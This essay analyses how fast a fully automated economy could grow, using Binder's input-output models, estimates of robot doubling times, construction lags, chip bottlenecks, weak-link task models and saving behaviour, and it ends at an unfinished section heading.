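Growth more than doubles between the top row and the bottom one, because longer working hours get more output from the same equipment. K therefore shrinks, while A stays the same because a tonne of steel still takes the same amount of ore. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still go blunt.

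At central cost estimates, that range means a doubling every 7 to 11 months. When Binder also allows for construction lags and costlier raw materials, the doubling time rises to 9 to 14 months. At that pace, thirty doublings would take 22 to 35 years, if resources lasted and technology never improved.

Equipment that runs for longer may wear out sooner. Binder assumes that equipment ages at the same rate however much it runs, which is reasonable for a pipeline but less so for a lathe. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with around-the-clock running and about 9 points lower with no stops at all, neither of which changes the result much.

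### How much robots and computing matter

Replacing people is cheap under the central cost estimates. A firm needs about ten cents' worth of robot bodies for each dollar it used to spend on manual wages in a year, plus about five cents' worth of data centre for each dollar it used to spend on wages of any kind. Including these costs lowers growth at current working hours from 0.61 to 0.56.

The table suggests that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth significantly. At current working hours, it cuts growth from 0.56 to 0.33 a year and lengthens each doubling from 1.2 years to 2.1, so thirty doublings take 63 years instead of 37. Binder, by contrast, wrote in August 2026 that even a tenfold rise would not affect growth significantly.

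The reciprocal of the growth rate, which is the capital stock measured in years of net output, helps to explain this. With free labour, it is about 1.6 years. Robots and data centres add less than two months at their central cost, but nearly a year and a half at ten times that cost, almost as much as all the other capital combined.

A tenfold overrun is also quite possible for computing. If Carlsmith's central figure lies in the middle of his ten-thousand-fold range, the top of the range is a hundred times higher. Binder notes that the cost of running an AI system of a given ability is falling rapidly, and that specialised systems already do many tasks with less computing power than a brain would need. The first automated economy could therefore grow considerably more slowly than the central estimate, then speed up as computing got cheaper. Robot bodies might not get cheaper as quickly. If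 they cost $300,000 each or wore out after a few months, making them would take up a large part of industry's output.

### The industries that would dominate

The mix of industries that grows fastest looks very different from today's American economy. The table gives the main industries at central costs.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at the maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
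| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Construction, machinery, metals, electronics and vehicles would together grow from about a tenth of output now to more than three-fifths. Machinery would increase the most, about sixteen-fold. Robots would be a minor product, because most of the work would go into the buildings and machines they use.

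Binder warns against reading the shares too literally, because they are in current dollars and relative prices would change. The shares still show which kinds of automation matter most. Industry could grow at this rate without automating childcare or legal work, but not if building sites still needed large human crews. Construction is the biggest item on the list, and conditions vary far more on building sites than in factories.

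In steady growth, every industry on the list expands at the same rate, and so does the power supply. When output doubles, energy use therefore doubles too, as long as the recipes stay the same.

### Other rich countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check that the result isn't peculiar to the United States. The international tables are coarser, dividing each economy into only 45 industries. Ireland and Britain had the highest rates, at 1.14 and 0.92 a year, but Binder sets both aside because multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earn with factories elsewhere, and there is a separate problem with the British figures for capital.

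The other 16 countries average 0.54 a year, or one doubling every 1.3 years. Germany is the slowest at 0.39 and France the fastest at 0.68. Thirty doublings would take 53 years at the German rate and 31 at the French rate. Germany and France have similar technology, so some of the gap may come from differences in how their statisticians measure capital. If so, the American figure could be off by a similar amount.

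Coarser tables also tend to give lower growth rates. The estimate for the United States is 0.54 a year with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398. Coarse tables combine fast-growing industries with slow ones, which limits how far the modelled economy can concentrate on the fast ones. Binder concludes that the typical country would reach about 0.6 with better data.

China is not among the 18, although its firms make nearly all of the world's humanoid robots and would probably build much of the first automated industry. Factories that rely more on workers and less on machinery need less capital per unit of output, so replacing their workers cheaply would allow faster growth. If Chinese industry is like this, its maximum growth rate would be higher than the American one, though it is harder to guess by how much.

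### A simpler estimate of the first robot doubling

In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that self-copying robots would take roughly a year to double in number for the first time. They call this a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

The method Davidson and Hadshar trust more compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that pace, factories would need about two years to produce their own worth. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate slightly because complex factories take more than a year to build. The calculation also leaves out labour, roughly half the cost of production, but they expect robots to cost less than people and to make up the difference by working day and night. They think highly capable AI could also run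 the factories two to four times as productively, which would bring the doubling time down to a year or less.

Two years is too long even before the last adjustment, because it ignores compounding. New factories start producing before the old ones have finished replacing their own value. If capital grew continuously at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year, it would double in about 17 months. On the other hand, Davidson and Hadshar count only manufacturers' capital, while Binder's method also includes the extra mines, roads and power stations that more factories would need.

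Their other method starts from the robot that pays for itself in five months and adds the cost of building new factories. It assumes that manufacturers now spread a factory's cost over ten years. If robots and factories doubled every two years, each robot's price would have to include five times as much factory cost. Even if the whole $100,000 price were factory cost, the robot would cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years. A two-year doubling time would therefore roughly cover the cost in the worst case, and a shorter one may be possible because the factory is only part of the price.

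Doubling the number of robots every five months would also mean building new factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years, which would be expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's present cost is human office work that AI would do almost for free.

Actual growth could be faster or slower than these calculations suggest. At first, people would help to build the robots, and carmakers and others could convert existing factories. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong. But the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar conclude their appendix with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings, rather than one year.

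Davidson and Hadshar's answer resembles Damon Binder's but is only partly independent support for it, because Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt gave them the idea of comparing output with capital. Davidson and Hadshar also need AI to make factories more productive to get the time down to a year, whereas Binder reaches a similar figure without that gain.

### How far to trust the number

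Input-output tables have a respectable record over short periods. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. But growth in those years was ordinary, and nobody has been able to test the method on an economy that doubles every year and has no workers.

The tables record dollars, while a growing industry needs tonnes and kilowatt-hours. But high or low prices don't distort the calculated growth rate, provided that all buyers pay the same price for the same thing. If statisticians measured steel in tonnes instead of dollars, every number in the steel row would be multiplied by one factor and every number in the steel column would be divided by it. The eigenvalue, and so the growth rate, would stay the same.

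Problems arise when one row combines different things. A dollar of simple chips and a dollar of the most advanced ones count as the same good if they share a row, although very different factories make them. Binder's capital figures are coarser still, covering only about 70 groups of industries. Each detailed industry is assigned the average of its group, so the most advanced chip factories may appear to need no more capital than ordinary electronics plants. Chips make up about half of the capital in an AI data centre, but data centres are only 0.5% of output at the maximum growth rate, so a moderate error there would hardly change the steady rate. A chip shortage in the early years could still hold up everything else, and a calculation of steady growth would not show that.

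Fixed recipes make estimated growth too slow in some ways and too fast in others. Engineers designed the production methods of 2017 around human workers and their wages, and an industry designed for robots would probably grow faster. Some recipes also include inputs that make little sense in an automated economy. The recipe for Binder's data centres, for example, still includes advertising, because real ones paid for it in 2017. But fixed recipes assume that a thousand times the output needs exactly a thousand times the inputs. The tables don't account for running out of good ore or suitable sites, and the capital figures cover equipment and buildings but not land. These omissions are minor for the first few doublings but become serious well before the thirtieth.

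The calculation also cannot show whether anyone would choose to grow this fast. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026) on a discussion forum, wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder concludes more strongly that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. This goes too far, since a fully automated society could also grow slowly because it consumed most of its output or restricted new factories by law. But the calculation does rule out one common reason for expecting slow growth, that machines take decades to reproduce themselves.

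Even a society that wanted to grow at the maximum rate could not do so immediately. American machinery makers produce about 1% of the country's output, and they would need to produce about 17%. Until they did, the economy would have too few machines, as in the two-industry example, and its first doublings would take longer than later ones.

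## The first doublings and construction delays

The first doubling of energy use is likely to take much longer than later ones, because American industry makes too little machinery and metal to grow at its maximum rate straight away. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how much longer, first with a single equation and then with a model of 71 industries.

### An automated sector inside the old economy

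Imagine that investors build factories staffed entirely by robots, and that these factories put everything they make into further factories. This automated sector has capital K, which grows by itself at the maximum growth rate g. Meanwhile the ordinary economy, whose yearly output Y stays constant, supplies the sector with machines and materials worth a share s of that output. The sector's capital therefore grows at the rate

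dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing, after t years it has

K = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the ordinary economy. For that it needs capital worth cY, where c is the capital-output ratio, or the number of years of output that the capital stock is worth. Setting K equal to cY and solving for t gives the time to the first doubling:

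t = (1/g) ln(1 + gc/s)

Binder takes 13% of GDP as a rough upper limit for s. Americans now invest that share in buildings, equipment and housing, and most of the rest of the economy makes things that an automated factory cannot use. At 13%, total output doubles in about five years. If investors divert only 0.1% of GDP, it still doubles in about twelve years.

Cutting s from 13% to 0.1% gives the automated sector 1/130 as much outside help. But the sector can make up the difference by doubling about seven times, which takes eight years at a growth rate of 0.6 a year. The table assumes that growth rate and a capital stock worth three years of output, and its results are close to Binder's rounded ones.

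| Share of GDP diverted | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 2.5% | 7.2 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

Low investment delays the first doubling but barely affects later ones, because by then the automated sector supplies nearly all of its own capital. An all-out effort would complete thirty doublings only about eight years sooner than a tiny one.

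The middle row is close to what one industry already spends. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that, or about 2.5% of American GDP. The firms are mostly buying data centres, which cannot build anything, but private investors are evidently willing to commit money on this scale before anyone has fully automated a factory.

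The equation is too simple because it treats all investment as interchangeable, as if money could always buy whatever the automated sector needed. In practice, investors would quickly order more machine tools than the makers could deliver. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, so that physical goods would become more expensive at first, and factories might even hire more people during the boom.

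### Planning the change industry by industry

The 71-industry model includes these shortages directly. Binder imagines a planner who decides, at every moment, how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its capacity allows. Materials for new capacity must come from the output left after industry has used up its inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and given consumers as much as they get today. Foreign trade stays at its present level, so all the growth comes from American factories. The model also assumes that production methods never improve.

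Whether a planner wants more electricity or more shoes, the quickest route over a long period is to move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay with it until near the end, and then switch to making the desired product. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by going out of the way to reach the motorway.

In the best plan, machinery and primary metals double within months, because their current output is so small compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities (electricity, piped gas and water) are the slowest of the important industries, because energy is already a large part of the economy, which leaves the planner less to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

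Since all production uses energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. It is also the model's closest measure of energy use, the quantity that would double thirty times, although it leaves out the fuel that lorries and aircraft burn. The table shows how many years utilities would take to reach each level of output after full automation.

| Output of utilities | Free labour, present working hours | Robots and computing at central cost, present hours | Robots and computing at central cost, around the clock |
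|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times today's | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times today's | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Paying for robots and computing has little effect on the time to the first doubling, but running plants around the clock nearly halves it. In that scenario, the first three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The steady rate for the 71 industries is one doubling every 0.98 years, so the rearrangement is almost complete by the third doubling.

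Even in this scenario, which assumes no construction delays and as much reinvestment as possible, energy production takes more than two years to double. The number of robots reaches about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Binder finds this broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimates of humanoid production, if the first robot factories get some extra time to start up.

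The model covers the United States, so the first doubling would be different in other countries. China already makes far more metal and machinery relative to the size of its economy, so it would need to rearrange its economy less.

### Scrapping what already exists

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, most of it in housing, offices, shops and hospitals that a fast-growing industrial economy would not need in such numbers. Converting this capital might be quicker than building everything new. Binder tests this by letting the planner demolish any industry's capital and reuse a fraction of the parts, either adapting the buildings or breaking them up.

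Converting existing capital to industrial use saves at most a few months, even if the planner recovers an unrealistically high fraction of it. Most of this capital supplies people with things they want to keep, and housing can't be turned into industrial equipment such as turbines. Postponing purchases of cars and other durable goods also has a negligible effect, because these purchases make up less than 2% of consumption in Binder's data.

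This result depends on keeping consumption at today's level. A government at war could close shops and stop all civilian building, which would free more trucks, cranes and steel than the model allows. But the houses would still be useless for making turbines, so most of the $50 trillion would contribute little.

### What construction time does to growth

So far, we have assumed that every new factory starts work as soon as the planner invests in it. Real factories take in steel and machinery for months before they produce anything, and in an economy that doubles every year, that delay slows growth considerably.

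Let r be the growth rate the economy could reach if new capital worked immediately, and let τ be the construction lag, the time in years between committing resources and getting the first output. If the economy grows at the rate g, it will be larger by a factor of e^(gτ) when the plants begun today come into service. To keep that larger economy growing at the same rate, industry must begin e^(gτ) times as much new capacity today as it would without a lag. The growth rate has to fall until today's output can cover this extra work:

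g·e^(gτ) = r

The unknown g appears twice, so the simplest way to solve the equation is by trial and error. For r = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, g is about 0.594, because 0.594 × e^0.297 = 0.594 × 1.346 = 0.80.

| Construction lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 26 years |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 14 months | 35 years |
| Two years | 0.38 | 22 months | 55 years |

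Delays of this length matter little to investors today. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a two-year lag adds about 10% to the cost of a factory at a 5% cost of capital. In an economy growing at 0.38 a year, the same lag more than doubles the cost.

Lags also weaken the effect of better machines. If engineers doubled r from 0.8 to 1.6 but plants still had a two-year lag, growth would rise only from 0.38 to about 0.54. Faster construction would therefore help an economy with excellent machines but slow building more than its engineers might expect.

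Binder uses one lag for buildings and a shorter one for equipment. With half a year for buildings and about five weeks for equipment, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66. If the building lag rises to two years, the rate falls to 0.48. This is higher than the rate in the two-year row of the table above, because buildings make up only about half of the capital and the machines inside them arrive sooner.

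The lag is also shorter than the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. In a six-month project, the first concrete is poured six months before the factory opens and the last machine is installed just before it opens, so the average lag is about three months. A half-year lag therefore corresponds to a one-year project, and a two-year lag to a four-year project.

### Delays during the first doubling

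Construction lags slow growth more at the start than they do once growth is steady. If industry runs around the clock, a half-year lag raises the time to the first doubling of utilities from 2.4 years to 4.1, an increase of more than three times the lag itself. Industry has to build up in rounds, first making more machinery, then using it to produce more metal, then using both to build power stations, and each round has to wait for the one before. The model also starts with no factories under construction, so nothing new opens for the first few months.

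Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic for an automated economy. He combines the lags with different savings rates, the share of output used to replace and add capital. The planner may save less if needed to keep consumption at today's level.

| Savings rate | Construction lag | Time to 2 times today's output of utilities | Time to 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
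| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

At 50% savings and a half-year lag, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Saving more than about 70% brings no further gain because the machinery and construction industries cannot expand any faster.

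These times could be too short, because the model begins with a mature automated economy. Real investors might hesitate for a year or two, and robot crews would take longer to put up their first buildings than later ones. But the model also begins with the industries of 2017, which could make the times too long. If firms expand machinery and power supply while AI is still improving, part of the rearrangement will be done before full automation. Binder does not estimate which effect is larger.

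### Construction times in practice

The half-year lag looks reasonable for ordinary factories. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, which gives a lag of less than three months. Most factories take one to two years to build, which means a lag of six to twelve months. Binder expects robot crews working day and night to finish large buildings in three to six months.

Shanghai is a favourable case, though, because Tesla could hire crews and cranes from China's whole construction industry. In an industrial explosion, every site would need them at once. The rest of the supply chain would also have to keep pace. Standard machinery arrives within weeks of an order, but Binder notes that specialised equipment can take more than a year.

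During the Second World War, when aircraft factories had first claim on resources, American fighter output grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. This makes the rapid early growth of machinery and metals in Binder's model more believable. It is weaker evidence about energy, because aircraft factories could take aluminium and electricity from other users, while a country that wants to double its whole power supply has no larger system to draw on.

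AI data centres are a more recent example. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarises an interview with the head of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the AI industry. According to the interview, American data-centre capacity was 75 gigawatts, with about 20 more to be added in 2026. At that growth rate, human builders under ordinary management double capacity in about three years.

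The new American data centres draw 20 gigawatts, a thousandth of the 20 terawatts that the world uses now. To double world energy use in four years, industry would have to add an average of five terawatts a year, 250 times what those data centres draw.

Forecasters disagree about whether power will hold back even the data centres. Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that scaling up power in the United States would not be a problem. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* gives a more pessimistic forecast for the years after 2030, when it projects that nuclear and solar plants will provide more of the supply, because the infrastructure they need takes far longer to build than data centres do. The later period matters more for a billion-fold increase, since quick additions to an existing grid can cover only a small part of the first doubling.

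Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and the grid, are another common cause of delay. American buyers have often had to wait two years or more for them. Most of that wait is a queue, during which the manufacturer has not started the customer's transformer or committed any steel or copper to it. The queue exists because there are too few transformer factories, and it shrinks as more of them open. In a steadily growing economy, only the time spent making and installing the transformer would remain as a lag, so only that time belongs in the lag equation.

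Project size can also lengthen delays. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in an AI project's computing power adds to the time between starting the project and using it, and that investors will want to see returns before they commit to the next step. Forecasts for 2026 suggest that spending has not slowed so far. The argument applies best to single projects that keep getting larger. An economy can double its power supply by building twice as many stations of the same size, and later stations need not take longer to build than earlier ones.

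### The dispute over leading-edge chips

Chipmaking is the industry most likely to fall behind. In Kandek's summary, Patel considers chip manufacturing, especially the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the main long-run limit on AI, ahead of power and data centres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. In the short term, Patel is more worried about clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made. LongPort reports that he called them the biggest bottleneck of this year and next. Memory chips are also in short supply. An interviewee in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* expects chip supply to become the "ultimate chokehold" on AI.

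Advanced AI might not remove these limits quickly. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* assumes that AI does all the engineering in a chip factory and rapidly trains technicians. Even then, ASML would make only about 65 EUV machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, because its specialised suppliers have their own production limits. Speeding up design work a hundred-fold would not help a supplier that had too few machines.

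But this analysis also assumes no humanoid robots, so it describes the period between cognitive and full automation, when AI still needs people to do physical work. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) likewise finds that a shortage of skilled people limits how much computing capacity chip factories can add by 2034, although it considers a significant expansion plausible. Cognitive automation would relieve part of that shortage, and capable robots could relieve much of the rest.

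Binder argues that chips would not be a bottleneck because data centres would need only a tiny share of output, so society could spend several times as much on chips without slowing the rest of industry much. Long construction times are also manageable if planners start early. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, a chip industry with a two-year lag would have to begin building today for an economy 3.3 times as large. That investment would be affordable as long as growth continued, though wasteful if it stopped.

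However, money cannot always buy faster expansion. If ASML's suppliers can double their output only every three years, spending ten times as much might just raise their prices.

How soon chips ran short would depend mainly on how much computing each robot needed. Binder assumes that a server drawing 12 kilowatts can control about thirty robots. The 20 gigawatts of data centres being added in the United States in 2026 could then control about 50 million robots, more than twice as many as his model has after four years. Eight years of additions at that rate, with no increase in chip production, would be enough for 400 million. AI systems doing office work would compete for the same chips, but if robots needed this little computing, a shortage would probably not delay the first doubling. A shortage could appear a few doublings later, when the number of robots was doubling every year and chip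 output had to grow as fast.

Older chip factories might make up some of the shortfall, since a robot's motors and sensors do not need the finest circuits. Controlling the robot is more demanding, and Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power of a brain goes up to about a hundred times the central figure that Binder uses. At the top of that range, the data centres of 2026 could control only 500,000 robots, and chip production would limit the ramp-up from the first year.

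## Human bottlenecks, consumption and law as brakes on growth

The doubling times calculated so far assume that machines can do all industrial work, that their owners reinvest most of the output, and that governments allow the expansion. Growth could stay far below its physical maximum if even one of these assumptions is wrong.

### Tasks that only people can do

A weak link is a task that nobody can automate or expand, so it limits total output. How tight the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At an elasticity of zero, an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for each frame. At one or above, extra machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work, and output has no upper limit.

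Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu derive the limits for the cases in between in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Take an elasticity of 0.5, and suppose that people must always do 5% of tasks. Total output, as a multiple of today's, is then

1 ÷ (0.05/h + 0.95/m)

where h is the amount of human work on each task that only people can do, and m is the amount of machine work on each of the other tasks. Both are multiples of the work that goes into the task today. If h stays at 1, ten times as much machine work raises output 6.9-fold, a hundred times as much raises it 16.8-fold, and a thousand times as much raises it 19.6-fold. Output can never pass 20 times today's level, which is only 4.3 of the thirty doublings.

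But automation also frees the workers who used to do the other 95% of tasks. If they all move to the remaining 5%, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many people and the limit rises to 400 times today's output, or 8.6 doublings. In general, if people must do a fraction f of tasks and the elasticity is σ, the limit with mobile workers is (1/f) raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). The table gives the results, with doublings in brackets.

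| Share of tasks that need people | Elasticity 0.33 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89 times (6.5) | 400 times (8.6) | 36,000 times (15) | 64 million times (26) |
| 10% | 32 times (5.0) | 100 times (6.6) | 3,200 times (12) | 1 million times (20) |
| 25% | 8 times (3.0) | 16 times (4.0) | 128 times (7.0) | 4,100 times (12) |

All of these limits are below thirty doublings, which is about a billion-fold increase. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output could grow that much only if fewer than about one task in 32,000 needed a person.

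The limit on output depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody knows well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and labour in the American economy. With a 5% human share, that range puts the limit between 230 and ten billion times today's output. The estimates come from an economy in which people and machines increased at fairly similar rates, so they are a poor guide to one with a million times as many machines.

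Binder thinks weak links would limit growth less. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Binder's 20 assumes no substitution but lets workers change jobs, whereas the limit of 20 above, from the formula with h fixed at 1, allows some substitution but keeps workers where they are. Without substitution or job changes, a single task that machines couldn't do would prevent any growth.

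Binder's answer therefore depends on workers moving to where the jobs are. An accountant can learn to inspect welds, but may refuse to move to a remote mine for the job.

Binder adds that by the time production had grown 20-fold, engineers would probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks. On his timetable for the first doublings, they would have roughly ten years, and they would have a strong incentive because the last tasks are worth the most. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who can move to the remaining tasks, automating half of all tasks allows at most two doublings of output, automating 90% allows 6.6, and automating 99% allows 13.3. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth would start slowly and become extremely fast near the end, even if firms automated the same number of tasks every year.

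History gives this argument some support. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened if American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at their actual pace. Total factor productivity in private business (the part of output growth that additional workers and equipment do not explain) would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did, but without new automation this would have added little to growth, because the slowly improving tasks would have held back the rest. Growth actually continued because firms kept finding new tasks to automate.

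That record shows that firms can keep removing weak links for seventy years, but not that they can remove the last ones. It also suggests that stalled automation would be very costly.

### Weak links in the economy and in the energy supply

A limit on economic output does not necessarily limit energy use. In the formula above, machine work can grow forever, but its effect on total output fades. After a thousand-fold increase in machine work, people would spend only about 2% of their money on what the machines made, so measured economic growth would almost have stopped while factories and power stations could still be doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu likewise argue that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if the value of world output did not.

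How much human bottlenecks slow the growth of energy use depends on which tasks still need people. Power stations can run without human babysitters, but if machines cannot repair transformers or keep mines safe, the supply of human labour will limit energy use as it does the rest of the economy.

Restrepo (2025) makes this distinction precise in *We Won't be Missed*. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for output to keep growing, since otherwise its value would rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while output grows, without becoming ever more valuable. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and delivering goods, while those of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and judging.

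Restrepo proves that an economy with AGI and enough computing power eventually automates all its bottleneck work. Suppose AI did every bottleneck task except one, which it left to people. The AI's share of the work would keep expanding while the people's share stood still. Sooner or later, the economy would gain more by moving some computing power to the neglected task than by using it anywhere else. Once machines do at least part of every bottleneck task, output becomes

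A × (Q + H) + N

Here Q is the economy's computing power and A is the output from each unit of it. H is the computing power needed to replace the people who work on the same tasks as machines, and N is the output of people who do supplementary work that machines don't do. Because people's work is now added to the machines' work instead of multiplying it, a fixed human population no longer limits growth. Output eventually grows as fast as Q, which Restrepo takes to include energy wherever AI does physical work.

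The proof assumes that AI can do every task with a finite amount of computing power, so it does not settle whether weak links would disappear. It also assumes that computing power grows without limit, and it gives no dates. It does show that energy use would grow more slowly if machines could never do some task in the energy supply, but that a preference for human waiters or novelists would not have this effect.

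Restrepo notes that the boundary between bottleneck work and other work depends on preferences and on how production works. The law could also move that boundary. If every new power station needed a human judge or inspector to sign off on it, signing off would become bottleneck work, even if an AI could easily check the plans.

People might also keep some decisions to themselves out of caution. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where AI systems remain too unreliable or too hard to control for owners to let them act alone. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity were as low as a third, output could grow only eight-fold. They think both numbers are unfavourable but not impossible. Such caution would probably affect energy more than a taste for human waiters would, since people would want to supervise large power stations and mines.

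### How much of the output people reinvest

Even a fully automated economy would grow slowly if people consumed nearly everything it made. The maximum growth rate, g, assumes that they consume nothing. To estimate a more realistic rate, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard result from economics known as the Ramsey rule:

growth = (g − discount rate) ÷ aversion to unequal consumption

The discount rate measures how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait, partly because a disaster might prevent them from enjoying it. The aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At an aversion of 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar, and at 2 they get a quarter as much.

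The rule comes from balancing the benefits and drawbacks of delaying consumption. Reinvested output grows at the rate g. But people dislike waiting, which the discount rate measures, and they will be richer later, so extra consumption will be worth less to them. This second effect lowers its value at a rate equal to the aversion multiplied by the economy's growth rate. People do best when g equals the two drawbacks combined, so g = discount rate + aversion × growth, and rearranging gives the rule.

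Binder cites estimates of the aversion between about 1 and 2. In a survey of more than 200 economists, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. His results correspond to an aversion of about 1.5 and a discount rate of about 10% a year. With construction lags and costlier raw materials included, these values cut the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 a year for industry running around the clock with realistic stops. The economy would then double every 2.2 years, and thirty doublings would take 65 years instead of 35. For industry running every hour of the week, they cut the growth rate from 0.95 to 0.57 a year. The economy would then double every 1.2 years, and thirty doublings would take 36 years instead of 22.

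A growth rate of 0.32 means that people reinvest about 54% of net output. The table shows what happens at other shares, assuming for simplicity that growth is proportional to the reinvested share. This assumption slightly understates growth at low shares, because construction lags reduce growth less in a slow-growing economy.

| Share of net output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Thirty doublings |
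|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 35 years |
| 54% | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 65 years |
| 20% | 0.12 | 5.9 years | about 175 years |
| 10% | 0.06 | 12 years | about 350 years |

Today's economy is close to the bottom of this table, because people consume four-fifths of what it produces and the rest mainly replaces worn-out capital. If an automated society kept the same habits, the ramp-up would take centuries even with perfect robots and no legal restrictions.

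But people would have much better reasons to save than they do now. At a growth rate of 0.59 per year, one machine becomes about 365 machines after ten years if all its output goes into making more machines. In Binder's model of the transition, societies that save 60–80% of output consume less at first, but within a few years they consume more than societies that save little, and by the eighth year far more. Saving half would not require much sacrifice either, since Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services people receive.

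The Ramsey rule is an unreliable guide to how much people would actually save. It describes a single planner, and its result depends heavily on how safe the future looks. If fear of war or of AI itself raised the discount rate from 10% to 30% a year, growth would drop from 0.32 to 0.19 a year, and thirty doublings would take about 108 years. Binder accepts that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in an economy that is changing so fast. An arms race would raise saving, while attractive new consumer goods or a dangerous world would lower it.

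### Who would want so much

In a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that companies make things because some person eventually wants them, so if people remain in control, the economy should grow no faster than their wants.

Consumer demand could absorb the first few doublings of physical output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output, which is more than three doublings. New luxuries that cheap production would make possible, such as custom-built mansions and personal robots, might account for several more.

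Ordinary consumption cannot plausibly use the energy from all thirty doublings. If eight billion people shared the energy equally after a billion-fold increase, each would have 2.5 terawatts, an eighth of what the entire world uses now. Nobody could use that much for familiar kinds of housing, travel and entertainment, because a day would still have only 24 hours. Factories that build factories make a profit only while someone expects to want the final product. If that expectation failed, investors would stop funding them, as they stop funding construction when a housing boom leaves a city full of empty flats.

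Another reader replied that the owners of automated industry could have other goals, such as competing in an economic or military arms race or remaking the world to suit an ideology or religion, and that there is no limit to what such projects can cost. The first reader called these very specific scenarios, not a normal extension of today's economy. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that if AI systems could own property and decide what to buy, human wants would no longer limit demand.

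The sceptical reader has the stronger argument about the later doublings. Full automation would make those doublings possible, but somebody would have to want enormous computations, enormous armies or something nobody has thought of yet. A forecast of thirty doublings therefore depends partly on assumptions about motives, which cannot be drawn from input-output tables.

### Rivals who reinvest more

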